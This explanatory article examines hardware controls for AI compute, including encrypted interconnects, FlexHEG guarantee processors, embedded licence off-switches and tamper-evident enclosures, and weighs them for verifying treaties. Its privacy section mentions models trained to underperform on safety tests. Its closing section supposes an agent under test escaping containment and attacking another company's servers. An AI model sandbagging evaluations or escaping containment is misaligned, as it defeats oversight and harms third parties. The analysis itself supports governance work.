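Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators, so a verifier also has to check how they are connected. NVIDIA GPUs in the same server exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. In the eight-GPU mode for Hopper chips, NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. Blackwell chips encrypt it for up to eight GPUs assigned to one virtual machine, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for a whole rack of the newer Vera Rubin chips.

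Some switches and network cards can also report on their own firmware, as NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains. For a run on 4,096 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, the verifier would need evidence from 512 servers and the network between them. Valid reports from all 512 would not rule out additional, undeclared servers.

Petrie and Aarne propose a way to control which devices can join a network. The owner declares the network, including an identity for each device. Every device then encrypts its outgoing data with a random session key and sends this key only to the approved recipients, encrypted with their public keys. An undeclared accelerator could receive the data but not read it. However, an attacker who takes over one device can read or forge messages from any device whose session key that device holds.

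### A guarantee processor for each accelerator

That protocol is part of a broader proposal by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025). In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they suggest sealing each accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small guarantee processor that monitors its work, a combination they call a FlexHEG.

Suppose two countries agree not to train any model using more than $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations. Each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own accelerator, and the processors would combine their counts over authenticated links. The owner could then show the other country a signed statement that the total was within the limit, without revealing the exact count or the model's design.

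The guarantee processor needs reliable access to what the accelerator is doing. Petrie and Aarne consider several sources:

- The accelerator's memory contains the weights and could provide snapshots for an audit.
- Its instructions show what kind of work it is doing, if it executes them faithfully.
- Network traffic shows how accelerators work together.
- Performance counters record operations and memory use.
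- Power use is hard to fake without physical changes, but gives less detail.

Some of these checks conflict with confidential computing. NVIDIA's current implementation stops third-party devices from reading GPU memory directly, and its full confidential mode turns off the performance counters because they could leak information about a customer's work. A guarantee processor that relied on direct memory reads or performance counters would need NVIDIA's help.

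Petrie and Aarne favour an interlock, a component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. It can treat the accelerator as a black box, so its builder needs less information from the manufacturer. One way to add it to existing servers is to replace the network card. However, a job that stays within one server would probably send little data through the network card, because the GPUs communicate over NVLink.

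They also suggest running some or all of the monitoring logic on an FPGA. Outsiders could audit its configuration, and its regular structure might make physical inspection easier. Using different versions of the same logic would also make it harder to plant a useful Trojan in the chip. In a GPU data centre, this FPGA is where most of the earlier checks could apply directly. Its bitstream would need a whitelist entry, a check during loading and repeated readback, because anyone who could rewrite it would control the monitor.

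The enclosure protects the accelerator and the guarantee processor from physical interference. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to leave a visible or measurable trace of tampering. A tamper-responsive one has sensors, such as a conductive mesh whose resistance changes if someone drills through it, and responds by erasing keys or destroying the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that apply a damaging voltage, or a large number of one-time fuses. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 W of heat per chip, which is difficult because openings for air or liquid can also let in tools.

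Building FlexHEGs into new accelerators would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones at the frontier. Even if manufacturers had started when the proposal appeared in April 2025, the total of 3.7 to 7.9 years means they would not have finished before late 2028. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, which helps explain their interest in parts that fit existing servers.

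### Licence checks spread across a chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, presents a simpler control with no central monitor. The manufacturer would place thousands of small security blocks throughout the accelerator, each controlling a minor but necessary function, such as routing data. Each block works as follows:

1. It starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip is switched on.
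2. It generates a 128-bit nonce, which the owner sends to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser returns a signed licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops performing its function.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

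$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^9} = 0.5\%$$

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari argues that this budget looks tight once a designer adds protection against voltage glitches and side-channel attacks. Petrie's main design stores only a public key, so a side channel has no secret to reveal, but glitches could still corrupt the licence check. Even if the blocks were three times larger, they would take up only 1.5% of the transistors.

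Petrie says the chip would have to send out about 10 kB of nonces, which could worry the owner of a data centre with no outside connection, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each would come to 160 kB. At one licence a day, a malicious chip that hid data in its nonces would take more than two years to leak 135 MB of weights, although a 256-bit encryption key would fit in two nonces.

The licence controls only whether the chip can work, so a licensed accelerator could train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. This makes Petrie's design less flexible than a FlexHEG. He suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular weights or workloads, which would make them more like a job gate.

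### What exists today

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Product |
| Tamper-responsive enclosures | Products for small cryptographic devices, but not for AI accelerators |
| Power monitor for a FlexHEG | Prototype |
| WADJET's job gate | Prototype on a small FPGA |
| Complete FlexHEG with an interlock | Design |
| Embedded off-switches | Design |

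Ansari reviews 20 hardware controls and finds that treaties depend most on some of the least developed ones. He rates physical inspection as ready to use, but says FlexHEGs and off-switches still need research and development. He also rates GPU attestation of workloads as needing more research, partly because he says it doesn't support several GPUs at once. NVIDIA's Blackwell mode now supports several GPUs in a single server, but not all the GPUs in a frontier training run.

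### Arguments for and against

One reason to build such controls is to verify agreements. A government may be unwilling to limit its AI development if it can't tell whether a rival is doing the same, but ordinary inspections could reveal military or commercial secrets. Petrie and colleagues argue that a guarantee processor could serve as the trusted third party that states struggle to find.

Hardware controls could also prevent theft. A FlexHEG could encrypt model weights so that only approved devices can read them, and a stolen chip with embedded off-switches would stop working when its allowance ran out. If malicious software took over the host, a separate guarantee processor could still block the transfer of weights to an unapproved device.

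Monitoring could expose what customers do with their accelerators. Petrie and colleagues reply that the guarantee processor would do its checks locally and release only a signed conclusion. This works for simple numerical limits, but they admit it would be hard to check privately that a developer hasn't trained a model to underperform on safety tests. Attestation itself also reveals information, since NVIDIA collects the IP addresses and GPU identities of those who use its reference service.

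Whoever issues licences could shut down another country's data centres. The proponents suggest requiring approval from several governments, but those governments could still dispute who gets a vote and how many votes are enough. Petrie and colleagues also separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the tamper response remotely. But they suggest that guarantee processors could block a chip if it hasn't installed an update in, say, three months. Anyone able to withhold those updates could then stop the chip without triggering the tamper response.

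Petrie's authorisation key and the guarantee processor create new points of attack. A thief with the key could license any number of chips, and someone who destroyed every copy of it could permanently disable them all. Petrie recommends splitting the key among several parties and keeping encrypted backups in different places. A faulty or malicious guarantee processor could also block legitimate work. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design, comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips, or using three processors from different makers and taking a majority vote. These precautions are sensible, but they add hardware and keys that also need protection.

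**Performance.** Petrie and Aarne guess that owners might accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary use and 5% if regulations required it. They estimate the cost of encryption on an H100 by assuming 75 operations per byte and dividing by the chip's $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. For NVLink traffic at 900 GB/s, this gives

$$\frac{900 \times 10^9 \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3.4\%$$

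of the chip's computing power. Encrypting all memory traffic would take about 11%, while PCI Express traffic would need only about 0.5%. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce these costs. NVIDIA reports minimal overhead for confidential inference on Blackwell, but this is its own test of one model family, and it doesn't include a guarantee processor.

Hardware controls may also matter less over time. Ansari reports that companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEGs could govern only frontier AI. Ansari also warns that the controls depend on a few companies making almost all advanced chips, which may no longer be true by the time the hardware is ready.

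### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

State-level tampering is the most difficult technical objection. NVIDIA's confidential mode is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break today's best enclosures. Ansari argues that the right standard depends on the attacker.

| Attacker | Realistic methods | What the hardware should achieve |
|---|---|---|
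| Company avoiding rules or licence fees | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Well-funded group outside government | Voltage glitches and side-channel attacks on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| State | Editing circuits with ion beams, or a backdoor added during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

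A state might succeed in altering one chip, but altering thousands individually would be slow and expensive. If it tampers with 100 of its 10,000 accelerators, and inspectors always notice a broken seal, examining 300 accelerators at random gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one of the altered ones. If the state alters only ten, that chance falls to 26%, but ten accelerators are of little use for frontier training.

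This reasoning doesn't cover a backdoor added to every chip at the factory, because no seal would be broken. Inspectors would have to take sample chips apart and compare them with the approved design.

Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable standard for checking whether a state has kept an agreement so far. It's less useful for enforcing commitments about the future, since a state that openly abandons the agreement won't care about leaving evidence. Petrie and Aarne say that such commitments need hardware that disables itself when someone tampers with it. For now, tamper-evident seals combined with inspections are probably more practical.

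### What a job check could contain

Containing an AI agent is a different problem from controlling the hardware it runs on. For example, an agent that a company is testing for hacking skills could get out of the test environment and attack another company's servers.

A job gate would help only if the agent also took over the accelerator's host and tried to start unapproved jobs. The agent's own jobs would presumably have valid approvals, because the company chose to run the test. The gate could not distinguish a harmless answer from a command to attack a website when both came from an approved language model, because both are produced by the same kinds of matrix multiplication on the same weights.

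A hardware job check would therefore probably not stop such an attack. Limits on the agent's network access and credentials would address it more directly.
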